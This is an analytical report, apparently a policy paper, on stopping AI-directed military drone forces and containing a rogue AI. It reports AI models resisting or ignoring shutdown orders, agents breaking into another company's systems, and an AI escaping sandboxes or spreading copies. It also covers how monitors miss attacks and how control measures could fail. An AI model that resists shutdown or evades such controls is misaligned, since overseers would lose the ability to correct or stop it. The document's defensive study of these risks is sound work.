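If the model directing the drones accepts a stop order, it can land them in a sensible sequence and report what it has stopped. None of the cruder safeguards can do that, so training a model to accept stop orders is worth the effort even though the results are the hardest to verify.

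Thornley proposes the kind of training that Cullen and colleagues tried, in which an agent comes to prefer one run to another only if both last equally long. Suppose the bridge robot scores 1 if it runs for the whole mission and 0.5 if somebody stops it halfway, and that trying to block a stop order takes 0.05 off either score. Blocking would leave it worse off at either length and gain it only a better chance of the longer run, which it doesn't value, so it leaves the order alone. It still has reason to hold the bridge well, because that raises its score at both lengths.

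This reasoning doesn't rule out resistance that uses none of the robot's resources, though almost any action takes some time or battery. A commenter on Thornley's proposal raised a more serious objection, doubting that such trained preferences would hold up in situations unlike the training. The commenter added that developers who could make them hold up could probably do the same for honesty, and so solve the safety problem another way. The objection is fair, but an army with other safeguards could still benefit from a model that usually accepted shutdown, provided the army didn't treat the training as a reason to drop those safeguards.

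Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers an AI that seeks its own shutdown, an idea Goldstein and Robinson also defend. In this version, the AI pursues useful work as a secondary goal for as long as it can't shut itself down. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, and they put a shutdown button just outside the inner one.

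Any ability that would worry the developers should also give the AI a way to reach the shutdown button. For example, they could tell the AI about a web page that shuts it down if anyone visits. If the AI ever gained free access to the web, or learned to talk people into doing things for it, its quickest use of that ability would be to get the page visited, which would shut it down before it did anything else.

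Conitzer sets out four conditions under which developers would never create a dangerous AI:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers try out an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI presses the button at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. The last may be the weakest, because after the off-switch shuts down a useful system, people will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and turn the system back on. If they repeat this often enough, a dangerous ability that nobody anticipated could appear. The AI might also escape only after years of work, when people have come to depend on it.

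The design suits a laboratory better than a battlefield, because an army gives its directing model radios, armed drones and officers who act on its advice, which are the kinds of power the inner sandbox is supposed to detect. If the model found the button during a battle, its lead nodes would still carry out their last orders.

### Limiting the reach of one node

If a lead node ignores the stop order, or never receives it, the damage depends on how many vehicles it commands. The vehicles have to enforce any limit on that number themselves, for example by accepting orders from only one lead node, because a faulty node may not follow a limit in its own software.

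Under this limit, if a missile destroys one of the three trucks, its twenty-five vehicles have no direction for the minutes it takes an officer to assign them to another node. Automatic reassignment would avoid that delay, but it could also let a faulty node take control of its neighbours' vehicles. In the running example, the limit also applies one level too low, because the directing model reaches the whole force even though each lead node reaches only a third of it. The army could put some vehicles under a second directing model, or have an officer approve any order that goes to more than one node.

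Sahoo proposes limiting what machines do as well as how many there are. Each action uses up part of an "irreversibility budget", and the harder the action is to undo, the more it uses. A machine that has used up its budget must pause until a person authorises it to continue. In Sahoo's invented mission, each of the eight drones has a budget of 5, but the group's total is capped at 25 instead of 40, so they can't all reach their individual limits. The budgets guard against many small, authorised moves adding up to something that nobody approved. They depend on someone scoring the actions correctly beforehand, which is difficult when the same move is harmless over a river and dangerous over a village.

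Using models from different suppliers in different units guards against a fault shared by every copy of one model. But each model needs its own tests and trained staff, and lead nodes from rival companies may coordinate badly under fire. Using different models also gives no protection if all the units depend on one radio design or one computer that issues keys.

A second supplier does protect an army from a shutdown it didn't order. On 12 June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most capable models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. An army using either model through the company's service could have lost access for up to nineteen days.

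Purchasing pressures favour buying identical systems. Vincent reports that the mission of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The cheapest way to do that is to buy one design in bulk. A single headquarters could still use several models, but someone would have to justify the extra expense.

### Signed orders and lost links

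A signed stop order carries a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. It also carries a time or a serial number, so that an enemy can't record a genuine order and resend it later. A small program outside the AI should check the signature and act on the result, because in ShutdownMod some models kept working after a check had confirmed the order.

Signatures protect against forged orders, but they can also make a vehicle reject a genuine one, as with the truck that still held last week's keys. An army could use separate keys for stop orders and for orders to move or fire. It could safely replace the stop keys less often, since a thief who stole one could ground the drones but not command them. Each vehicle might hold three stop keys, issued by three different offices, and accept a stop order signed with any of them. If each key has a 2% chance of being out of date, and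 the three lapse independently, all three will be out of date on about eight vehicles in a million. However, the enemy would then have three keys to steal, any one of which would be enough to halt the force in mid-battle.

Signing a halt order doesn't help if the order never reaches the drone. What happens then depends on the drone's lost-link behaviour. If it is set to land or fly home, losing contact halts it, but an enemy with a strong enough jammer can then send the whole force home. A compromise is to let a drone that has lost contact keep watching the river but not fire. Flying home also has risks, especially if the jamming has disrupted satellite navigation or the route crosses friendly troops who shoot at drones.

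Designers also have to decide which connection must fail before a drone registers a "lost link". A drone may still have a working connection to its lead node after that node has lost contact with headquarters. The drone's software would report no fault, even though no person could reach the drone. "Lost link" should therefore mean lost contact with an operator, even if the machines are still connected to one another.

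### Permission that runs out

Expiring authority is permission to act that lapses unless an operator renews it. If operators stop sending renewals, a drone loses its permission when the time runs out, even if it is cut off from them or ignoring them.

The time limit is hard to choose. Suppose an army flies 100 sorties against an enemy who jams its radios. The jamming lasts more than 20 minutes on 15 of them, and more than an hour on 5 of those 15.

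| Time limit | Longest unauthorised action | Sorties lost per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 15 |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 5 |

The longer limit saves ten sorties in every hundred, but triples how long a drone could act after its operators have withdrawn their permission. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often they need to stop a drone they can't reach. If it happens once in a thousand sorties, the longer limit saves 100 sorties for every 40 extra minutes of unauthorised action. The shorter limit is then better only if a minute of unauthorised action does more harm than losing two and a half sorties. It probably doesn't if the drone is unarmed and watching a river, but it easily could if the drone is armed and over a village.

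The army could therefore set separate limits, such as an hour for permission to fly and 20 minutes for permission to fire. Some of the 15 sorties would still be useful, since a drone that may no longer fire can go on taking photographs. Similarly, in the invented mission for Sahoo's framework, agents check in every 15 minutes, and one that misses a check-in may take only reversible actions until contact returns.

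Battery life also affects the comparison. A quadcopter that can fly for 40 minutes will come down before a 60-minute permission expires, so unless an automatic dock recharges it, the longer limit only doubles the maximum time it can keep operating. The ground robots and the lead nodes in their trucks could operate for the full hour.

Expiring authority fails if the machine can renew its own permission or reset the clock that measures it. It also fails if an officer renews it without thinking. A 20-minute limit requires 72 renewals a day even if each renewal covers the entire force, and by the second week most officers would press the button out of habit. An enemy who learned the limit could also try to jam communications for slightly longer.

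The same principle could apply to the data centre. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for AI chips that work only with a valid licence. The think tank says versions of the technology exist but would have to withstand sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate. An army would also want to issue its own licences, because any other issuer could switch off its command system.

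### A cut-off the AI does not control

The red button in Palisade's experiment relied on software, a weakness that a hardware cut-off avoids. In a ground robot, the cut-off could be a small receiver with its own battery, wired to a relay between the main battery and the motors. The robot's computer has no connection to the receiver, so it can't alter or delay the signal. The cut-off can stop the robot even if the controller freezes or a stop order gets stuck in a queue, and it prevents a later instruction from setting the robot moving again.

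Flying machines need a more elaborate shutdown system because they have to land before they are switched off. The relay could disconnect the main computer and give control of the motors to a simple autopilot that can only land, while another relay breaks the weapon's firing circuit. The equivalent in a data centre is a breaker that a person opens by hand and that no remote system can close. Both data centres would need one, with someone authorised to use it on duty at each.

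The extra parts add weight and cost, and give the enemy another receiver to attack. A cut-off can also fail unnoticed, because a stuck relay looks normal until somebody tries to use it. After two or three false trips, a mechanic may wire around the cut-off to keep the vehicle running.

A cut-off that depends on receiving a radio signal is useless under jamming, so the relay should open by itself when permission runs out. Railways have used the same principle for more than a century. Perez notes that in 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes. In the common design, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a broken hose stops the train.

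### What commanders accept

Torges sorts safeguards for military AI into three groups, based on how states control nuclear weapons, where a handful of people also command overwhelming force. Integrity of command ensures that the force acts only on genuine orders, including by using signatures and protecting the systems that carry orders. Containment keeps a fault in one node from spreading to the whole force, by using varied machines and limiting their reach. Soundness of command checks the order itself, for example by requiring more than one party to agree before the force acts or by letting subordinates refuse an order on narrow grounds such as illegality.

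The best-known nuclear precedent for integrity of command is the permissive action link, a coded lock built into a weapon. A crew that has the weapon but not the code can't arm it. The United States began fitting these locks in the 1960s, starting with weapons in Europe that allied soldiers or thieves might have seized. Like expiring authority, the locks keep a weapon from working without permission.

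However, the precedent is weaker than it looks. A nuclear weapon can sit in a bunker for decades and needs its code once, whereas a drone might need permission every 20 minutes while an enemy jams its radio. The lock also controls only whether a weapon can be armed, so it can't call back a missile that has already been launched.

Torges expects commanders to accept integrity and containment because both protect their control from hackers and misaligned machines. They tend to resist soundness of command because it restricts them, and a commander usually has to agree to a restriction before it takes effect. The American nuclear system follows the same pattern. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists its core requirements as "assured, timely, secure, survivable, and enduring". All five concern whether the president's order gets through safely,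 not whether it is a good order. Launch crews work in pairs, but they check that an order is genuine, and the president needs nobody's consent to give it.

This suggests that how people receive the same off-switch will depend on who holds it. Commanders will probably welcome expiring authority if they renew it themselves, because the machines then can't act without orders. If a civilian official in the capital renews it, a commander can lose the drones during a battle because of someone else's judgement. Torges may also be somewhat optimistic about containment. It protects commanders, but it costs money every year, and the danger it guards against may never appear during a commander's time in the post.

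### What the rules require

The current American policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". The department must also be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or get further input from its operator. This is close to giving the weapon authority that expires, although the directive leaves commanders and operators to set the limits.

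Those passages set no maximum time for a shutdown and don't say what should happen when the radio fails. The directive also exempts unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. A directing model that plans the battle but never fires might be exempt too, even though it has more influence than any one drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* considers treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system, and says this would require a new definition.

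The update that President Trump ordered in June was due in early September, but the 2023 text is still the published version. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update must ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. CSIS notes that the order also sets the directive's first fixed revision cycle, with a review every year.

A law would be harder to change than a directive. Draft text from the U.S. Senate (2026) would require operators to "retain a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended or illegal ways. According to Perez, Congress had enacted no federal regime for stopping AI as of October.

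British and NATO policy is worded more generally. The Cove, a professional development site run by the Australian Army, quotes the British standard of 2024 as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principle as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies what kind of switch to build, but NATO's principles also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

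In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement. On 4 September 2026, a United Nations group of governmental experts adopted a report on autonomous weapons by consensus. That consensus broke down at the review conference in Geneva in November, where Russia first blocked the agenda and then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold. States agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument, but its content is unclear, so it may or may not cover deactivation.

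The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already applies to the village. It requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, which officers can't do if they can't reach their drones.

Armies can copy little from civilian law on halting AI systems. Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements for stopping a system in only seven. None of them fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may resume. The European Union's AI Act requires a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems, but it exempts military systems.

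Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI. Of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, roughly 80% involved no stop. For harms to people's finances or information, the legal authority to stop the system was usually missing. For physical harms and AI agents, the technical means were usually missing. The exact shares are uncertain because the models had to judge what could have happened. But drones directed by an AI agent fall into both the physical harm and AI agent categories, which suggests that a better-worded rule would not help much without better equipment.

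### What AI companies have built

AI companies have done more than most governments to build ways to halt their own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is fast for a data centre, but a drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel about half a kilometre in that time.

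After the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios, OpenAI also set an AI monitor to read its agents' written reasoning and alert staff to dangerous behaviour. OpenAI says the monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. After an alert, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This default is useful because nobody has to prove that something is wrong before the agents halt. An army could adopt the same default, but 30 minutes would be too long to wait, since at the pace of the first day of the war with Iran it would strike about 21 targets in that time.

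Alarms of this kind also miss a lot. Anthropic tested its monitoring on forty simulated attacks, running each ten times. Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so the figures may not apply to ordinary misbehaviour. Still, they suggest that officers should not wait for an alarm if they can see drones over a village.

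The software company Salesforce sells a product that blocks an AI agent's credentials, the keys and passwords it needs to use other systems. An operator can cut off one request, one agent or a whole company account. In the nearest military equivalent, vehicles would stop accepting the directing model's keys, but every vehicle would first have to receive notice that those keys were no longer valid.

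Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which THE Journal reported in September 2026, requires the company's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. In October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop one in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web. That demand is reasonable for a data centre. For a drone behind enemy jamming, an army could meet it only by accepting that the drone may not stop until its permission expires, up to 20 or 60 minutes later.

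### Tests that would show a halt works

To find out whether a halt works, an army has to send stop orders and record what happens. Inspecting the parts isn't enough, because the failures often lie in how the parts fit together. The most useful drills would use unarmed vehicles in bad conditions.

| Condition in the drill | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The order comes just before the mission succeeds | Does the model delay in order to finish? |
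| Jamming outlasts the time limit | Does permission really lapse, and what do the drones do then? |
| One truck holds last month's keys | Do its vehicles still accept a genuine stop order? |
| Technicians switch off the first data centre | Does the copy in the second one take over? |
| A test team plays the directing model and passes nothing on | Do the vehicles stop without its cooperation? |
| False stop orders arrive among the genuine ones | Can an enemy halt the force? |

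The test should mainly measure the time from the officers' decision until the last vehicle stops. The testers should keep watching for another hour in case something starts again. Sahoo suggests certifying systems by how much of an intended correction they carry out, with a pass mark of 90% for large corrections and 60% for moderate ones. Those marks may be reasonable for a change of route, but the mark for a stop order must be 100%, because a drone that only partly complies would still be searching the village.

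It takes many drills to show that stop orders work reliably. If 300 independent stop orders all succeed, the army can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. A drill with 75 vehicles counts as only one test of what they share, such as the headquarters staff, the keys and the directing model. At one drill a week, 300 drills would take almost six years, and a software update during that time could make the earlier results obsolete.

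Brief halts during ordinary operations would provide the evidence faster. Sahoo proposes sending machines small, harmless corrections that they can't distinguish from routine commands, and checking that they obey. An army could add short, real stops at random times, perhaps one a day when the valley is quiet. It would then have its 300 results in ten months, and the officers would get used to giving the order. The model would also be less able to behave well only in tests, because it couldn't know which stop orders were drills. But results from quiet days are weak evidence of how the model would behave in the middle of a battle, so the army would still need full exercises in which a halt appears to prevent the model from completing its mission.

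## What could be done if the first attempt to stop it failed

Drills can make a halt more reliable, but an army also needs a plan in case the halt fails. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. Without a plan, officials would have to work out their response during the crisis. RAND has run a game that shows how they might do this.

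### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. Of the fifty players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

At the start of the game, attacks have hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attacks. The agents have spread through systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

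In every run, the players most wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had done it, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

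The officers in the running case have a smaller version of this problem. They know whose drones are over the village but not why the drones ignore the stop order. They would replace an expired key, but they would cut the links if the cause were a hacker or a resisting model. The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres, protecting military communications and preparing to disable dangerous robots. The officers could likewise ground the drones before they know the cause.

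The players also asked for a list of what to unplug. They had no good idea which infrastructure was most at risk, so they used the government's standard list of critical sectors, which is far too broad to guide a shutdown. They wanted to turn off particular robots and vehicles instead of all of them, but doubted that the government could do even that. It would need to know which machines were in use and get help from their manufacturers, some of which are abroad. Some players argued for switches physically built into the machines. Two groups also worried that giving the government the power to switch off so many products would raise security and civil rights problems.

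The exercise does not show how likely any of this is, because RAND wrote the attack into the scenario and told the players its cause. Hiding the culprit for the first half also made attribution look especially important. The game did not test whether a list or a switch would have helped. Many players thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second half, but they were judging a scenario in which the agents had already spread everywhere.

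### Cutting the links, the power and the batteries

An army whose AI runs at a few known sites has much better options. It can isolate the AI's networks, cut power to its computers and disable its vehicles.

The officers should first unplug the links from both data centres to the three trucks, because if they cut power to the first data centre while the second is still connected, the second will take over. Unplugging the links leaves the model running but unable to give orders. Technicians can then switch off the servers and any backup generators at each site. Unplugging the network may also cut off other units that share it, so the officers need another way to reach their own people, such as a separate radio or a messenger. One group of players in the RAND exercise asked for trusted communications for this reason.

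The lead nodes will still be carrying out their last order, so somebody has to go to each truck and turn it off. The army can ground the drones without reaching them, by telling the ground crews to stop changing batteries. All sixty would be down within about 40 minutes, provided someone also cut the power to any automatic docks. But some might come down in the village with live warheads. The ground robots would keep going for longer, and soldiers might have to immobilise or destroy them. Approaching an armed robot that has failed to respond to a stop order is probably the most dangerous job in the plan.

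Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that each kind of measure can be narrow or broad. An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and block one network address or many. They suggest that before ordering a shutdown, officials should find out where the trouble comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. Officials can easily overlook who controls it. If a contractor runs the second data centre, for example, the plan may depend on calling the contractor's night shift, and nobody at headquarters may have the number.

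Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts these measures into three classes by how much disruption they cause. Class 0 affects at most a single facility. Class 1 closes groups of data centres, parts of a network or fleets of robots. Class 2 shuts down power and production over a wide area, which could harm billions of people by depriving them of medical care, food and water. As a rough rule, Gruetzemacher would use each class only when the damage from the AI exceeds the damage the measures would do.

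He also proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as several AI systems setting one another off. Operators could reset these quickly, like the breakers that halt trading when a stock market falls. For an AI that works to undermine human control, he proposes increasingly severe steps, each of which stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. This distinction is sensible, but he doesn't say how anyone would tell the two cases apart early on. Officers who can't tell could trip the circuit breaker at once and refuse to reset it until they know the cause.

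### Nuclear explosions in space

Local measures assume that the operators know where the AI is. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a much worse case, in which the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. It examines three measures with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools sent against the rogue system.

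The electromagnetic pulse would come from nuclear weapons detonated high above the Earth, and it would induce a sudden voltage in wires and circuits on the ground. Its electric field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre. That puts 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy the small components attached to it. Longer wires pick up more of the energy.

Walls weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, so the same antenna would pick up about 50 volts, and Vermeer suspects that large data centres are among the better-shielded buildings. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. He concludes that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

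An electromagnetic pulse attack would take many nuclear weapons. One detonation produces a field above 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The contiguous United States covers about eight million, so Vermeer estimates that covering it would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere needs time to recover between detonations, which would give the AI and other governments time to react.

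Those governments might respond with nuclear weapons of their own, because the attack would look like the start of a nuclear war. Even if they did not, the pulse could hurt the defenders more than the AI. The electrical grid's long wires make it more vulnerable than a shielded server, and people need the grid for hospitals, water and any further fight against the AI. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover first. Vermeer doubts that a pulse is viable, and notes that cutting power to the targets would do less harm where they are known.

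### Shutting down the internet

Without the internet, an AI that had spread widely would find it harder to copy itself further or coordinate its copies. But the internet has no central off switch, because its designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail.

Vermeer considers three ways to shut it down. One is to stop the large backbone networks from announcing routes for traffic. To do this worldwide, the United States would need to control nearly all these networks at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. Their monitoring systems might also reverse the change automatically.

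Another option is to shut down the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. This looks more practical, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers are in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, so losing the names would affect people more than the AI.

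The last option is to disconnect cables and exchanges, the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 1,500 exchanges and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Satellites and private links also carry traffic. Closing the busiest exchanges would slow traffic a great deal but not stop it, and would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world. Many of those sites are in countries that would first have to agree.

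Shutting down the internet would at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, and coordinate that search without the internet while the shutdown was also causing banks, emergency services and industrial controls to fail.

### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tool that might be used against a rogue system, though neither exists. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A hunter-killer AI would find and delete the rogue system's copies.

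Either tool would need to be good at getting into computers and staying there, and the hunter-killer would also have to remain under human control. Vermeer thinks these requirements may conflict. If the hunter-killer had to wait for permission to act, it could lose to an opponent that didn't, but giving it enough freedom to win might lead to a second loss of control. A built-in off-switch would help people remove digital vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it first. The defenders would have the advantage of being able to run their tool on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could seize.

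Vermeer considers such tools highly speculative but more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown. Gruetzemacher would use them later, to remove an AI that other measures had already contained, because the tools can't quickly cut off its power or connections.

### One army's model or a system spread worldwide

| Measure | One military system at known sites | A system spread worldwide |
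|---|---|---|
| Isolate its networks | Works within minutes if staff know every link | Slows it in the places that act |
| Cut power to its computers | Works at each site, once the generators are off too | Requires finding the sites, or blacking out whole regions |
| Disable its vehicles | Works for drones as their batteries run down; dangerous for armed ground robots | Needs help from many manufacturers and owners |
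| Electromagnetic pulse | Far more harmful than cutting the power | Uncertain effect, with a risk of nuclear war |
| Internet shutdown | Little use if the army runs its own network | Contains it at best, at great cost |
| AI tools | Unnecessary if people can reach the machines | Perhaps the best of the global options, but nobody has built one |

The global options are therefore nearly useless in the running case, but the army has simpler ones. Its advantage comes from knowing where the copies are. If a search has a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, it has about a 5% chance of missing at least one of five copies: one in each of the two data centres, a backup, a test version and the supplier's original. With 200 copies, that chance rises to about 87%.

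Gruetzemacher expects that a much larger response will be needed once an incident involves more than one data centre, because the AI will then probably have spread to many. An army that has a planned second site is an exception, but only while its list of copies is accurate. Somani and colleagues warn that, however an AI reaches other machines, containment may fail if it gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

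### Recognising the emergency

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It proposes watching for seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a mistaken goal learned in training, and gradual drift in behaviour. A scale from 0 to 5 rates how serious the evidence is. At level 1, the indicators appear only in research. At level 2 there are isolated incidents in real use, and by level 4 the incidents are widespread and have caused measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrections no longer work.

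The Hugging Face break-in is hard to place on this scale. The agents were taking part in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but they compromised another company's real systems. The scale also tracks AI in general over months, while an army needs warnings about its own model within hours. In the running case, the model might pass from level 0 to level 5 in an afternoon. More useful signs would be a vehicle that accepts orders from the wrong truck, a correction that the model only partly follows, or a request for fuel that no officer made. The army should decide beforehand how to respond to each sign, because a warning with no agreed response mostly adds to the confusion.

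The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the scale, also ran two tabletop exercises and found that people poorly understood what a loss of control would involve. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) argues that once society becomes vulnerable to such an event, testing, monitoring and emergency planning will have to continue indefinitely. An army would probably need a dedicated budget and assigned staff for this work.

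### Who may order a shutdown

The main American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 23 July 2026. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security could order developers to do so. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the triggers include a loss of control, or unintended AI conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

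The deaths in RAND's scenario would pass that threshold, but the secretary would first have to know that an AI had caused them, and the players didn't learn that for a week. The bill is also a poor fit for the river valley. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the orders as going to companies, and a company may be unable to reach a copy in an army's own data centre. The officers on duty are the people who can act within minutes, so an army needs its own rule about who takes over if they fail, and who may then cut power to a base or a town.

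In Britain, Alex Sobel's amendment to a cyber security bill would let ministers take last-resort powers to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. The government rejected the idea of a kill switch in September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere. That objection is reasonable for a model running abroad, but not for one directing drones from a British data centre.

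The country where a company is based has much more power. *Anthropic’s AI shutdown and the risk to Canada’s data centres* recounts how an order from Washington led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide in June, three days after its launch. The order did not require a kill-switch law. But the shutdown was a side effect of a restriction on foreign users, so it is a poor template for an emergency.

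Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the proposals leave unclear who decides, what the order covers and when it is justified. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* adds that a shutdown procedure needs testing, and reports that none of three current proposals in California and Congress had become law by 23 November. According to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*, Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants regular tests involving the leading AI companies, which would also have to report serious incidents.

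### Backups for people, and a line to the other side

Leaders will hesitate to cut the power if that kills people. Suppose that blacking out a region would kill 100 people, mostly those who depend on medical equipment. Under Gruetzemacher's rule, leaders should cut the power only if the AI threatens more than about 100 lives. If generators and stocks of medicine reduced the deaths to 20, they could act against a much smaller threat, and so perhaps days earlier.

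The players in the RAND exercise asked for backups for finance, food and health care. Gruetzemacher would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. He also thinks good backups would deter an AI that plans ahead, since a threat to cut the power is more credible if people can live without it for a while. This deterrence works only if the AI takes such threats into account, but the backups would also be useful in an ordinary blackout.

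Cooperation between rivals is harder to prepare. Players in every run wanted to work with China once they knew that an AI was responsible, and thought that a back channel set up beforehand would help. Vermeer also expects advance coordination to provide better options than any one country would have alone. But the players feared that other states would take advantage of the crisis, and asked for ways to deter them.

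The officers at the river have the same dilemma. If they tell the enemy that their drones are out of control, they reveal that nobody is properly defending the valley. If they stay silent and a drone strikes across the border, the enemy may take it for a deliberate attack. A short message agreed in peacetime, meaning only that certain machines are not acting on orders, would reveal less than an explanation improvised during the battle. The enemy would still have to believe the message, and an army could use it to disown a deliberate attack.

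### Recovery without letting it return

Once the drones are down and the servers are off, the army will want to use its systems again. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat recreates the original problem. The AI could survive as a copy that nobody found and restart when the power or network returned, and it might have learned from its first failure.

The danger exists even if the AI has no plan to return. A truck that restarts may resume its last order, which still includes the village. A technician who restores the data centre from the previous night's backup also restores the model, with the same fault. The backups that let an army recover quickly from a missile strike are therefore a hazard here, and the army needs some backups that contain its maps and messages but not the model.

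Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" for checks, and keeping networks disconnected while the power returns. In the running example, the officers could clear the old orders from each truck, test one vehicle at a time without its weapons, and reconnect the data centres last. If they never discover why the model ignored them, they should leave it off and use another model or human pilots. Replacing all the computers and network equipment would give nearly complete confidence, but Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would pay for that except after a disaster.

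The hardest decision will be how long to wait before switching the model back on. A hidden copy with no network does nothing, so a quiet week doesn't show that the search found every copy. The troops on the near bank have no drones while they wait, and the pressure to restart the model grows with each quiet day. The officers can resist it for longer if the army has kept enough pilots in training to hold the valley without the model.
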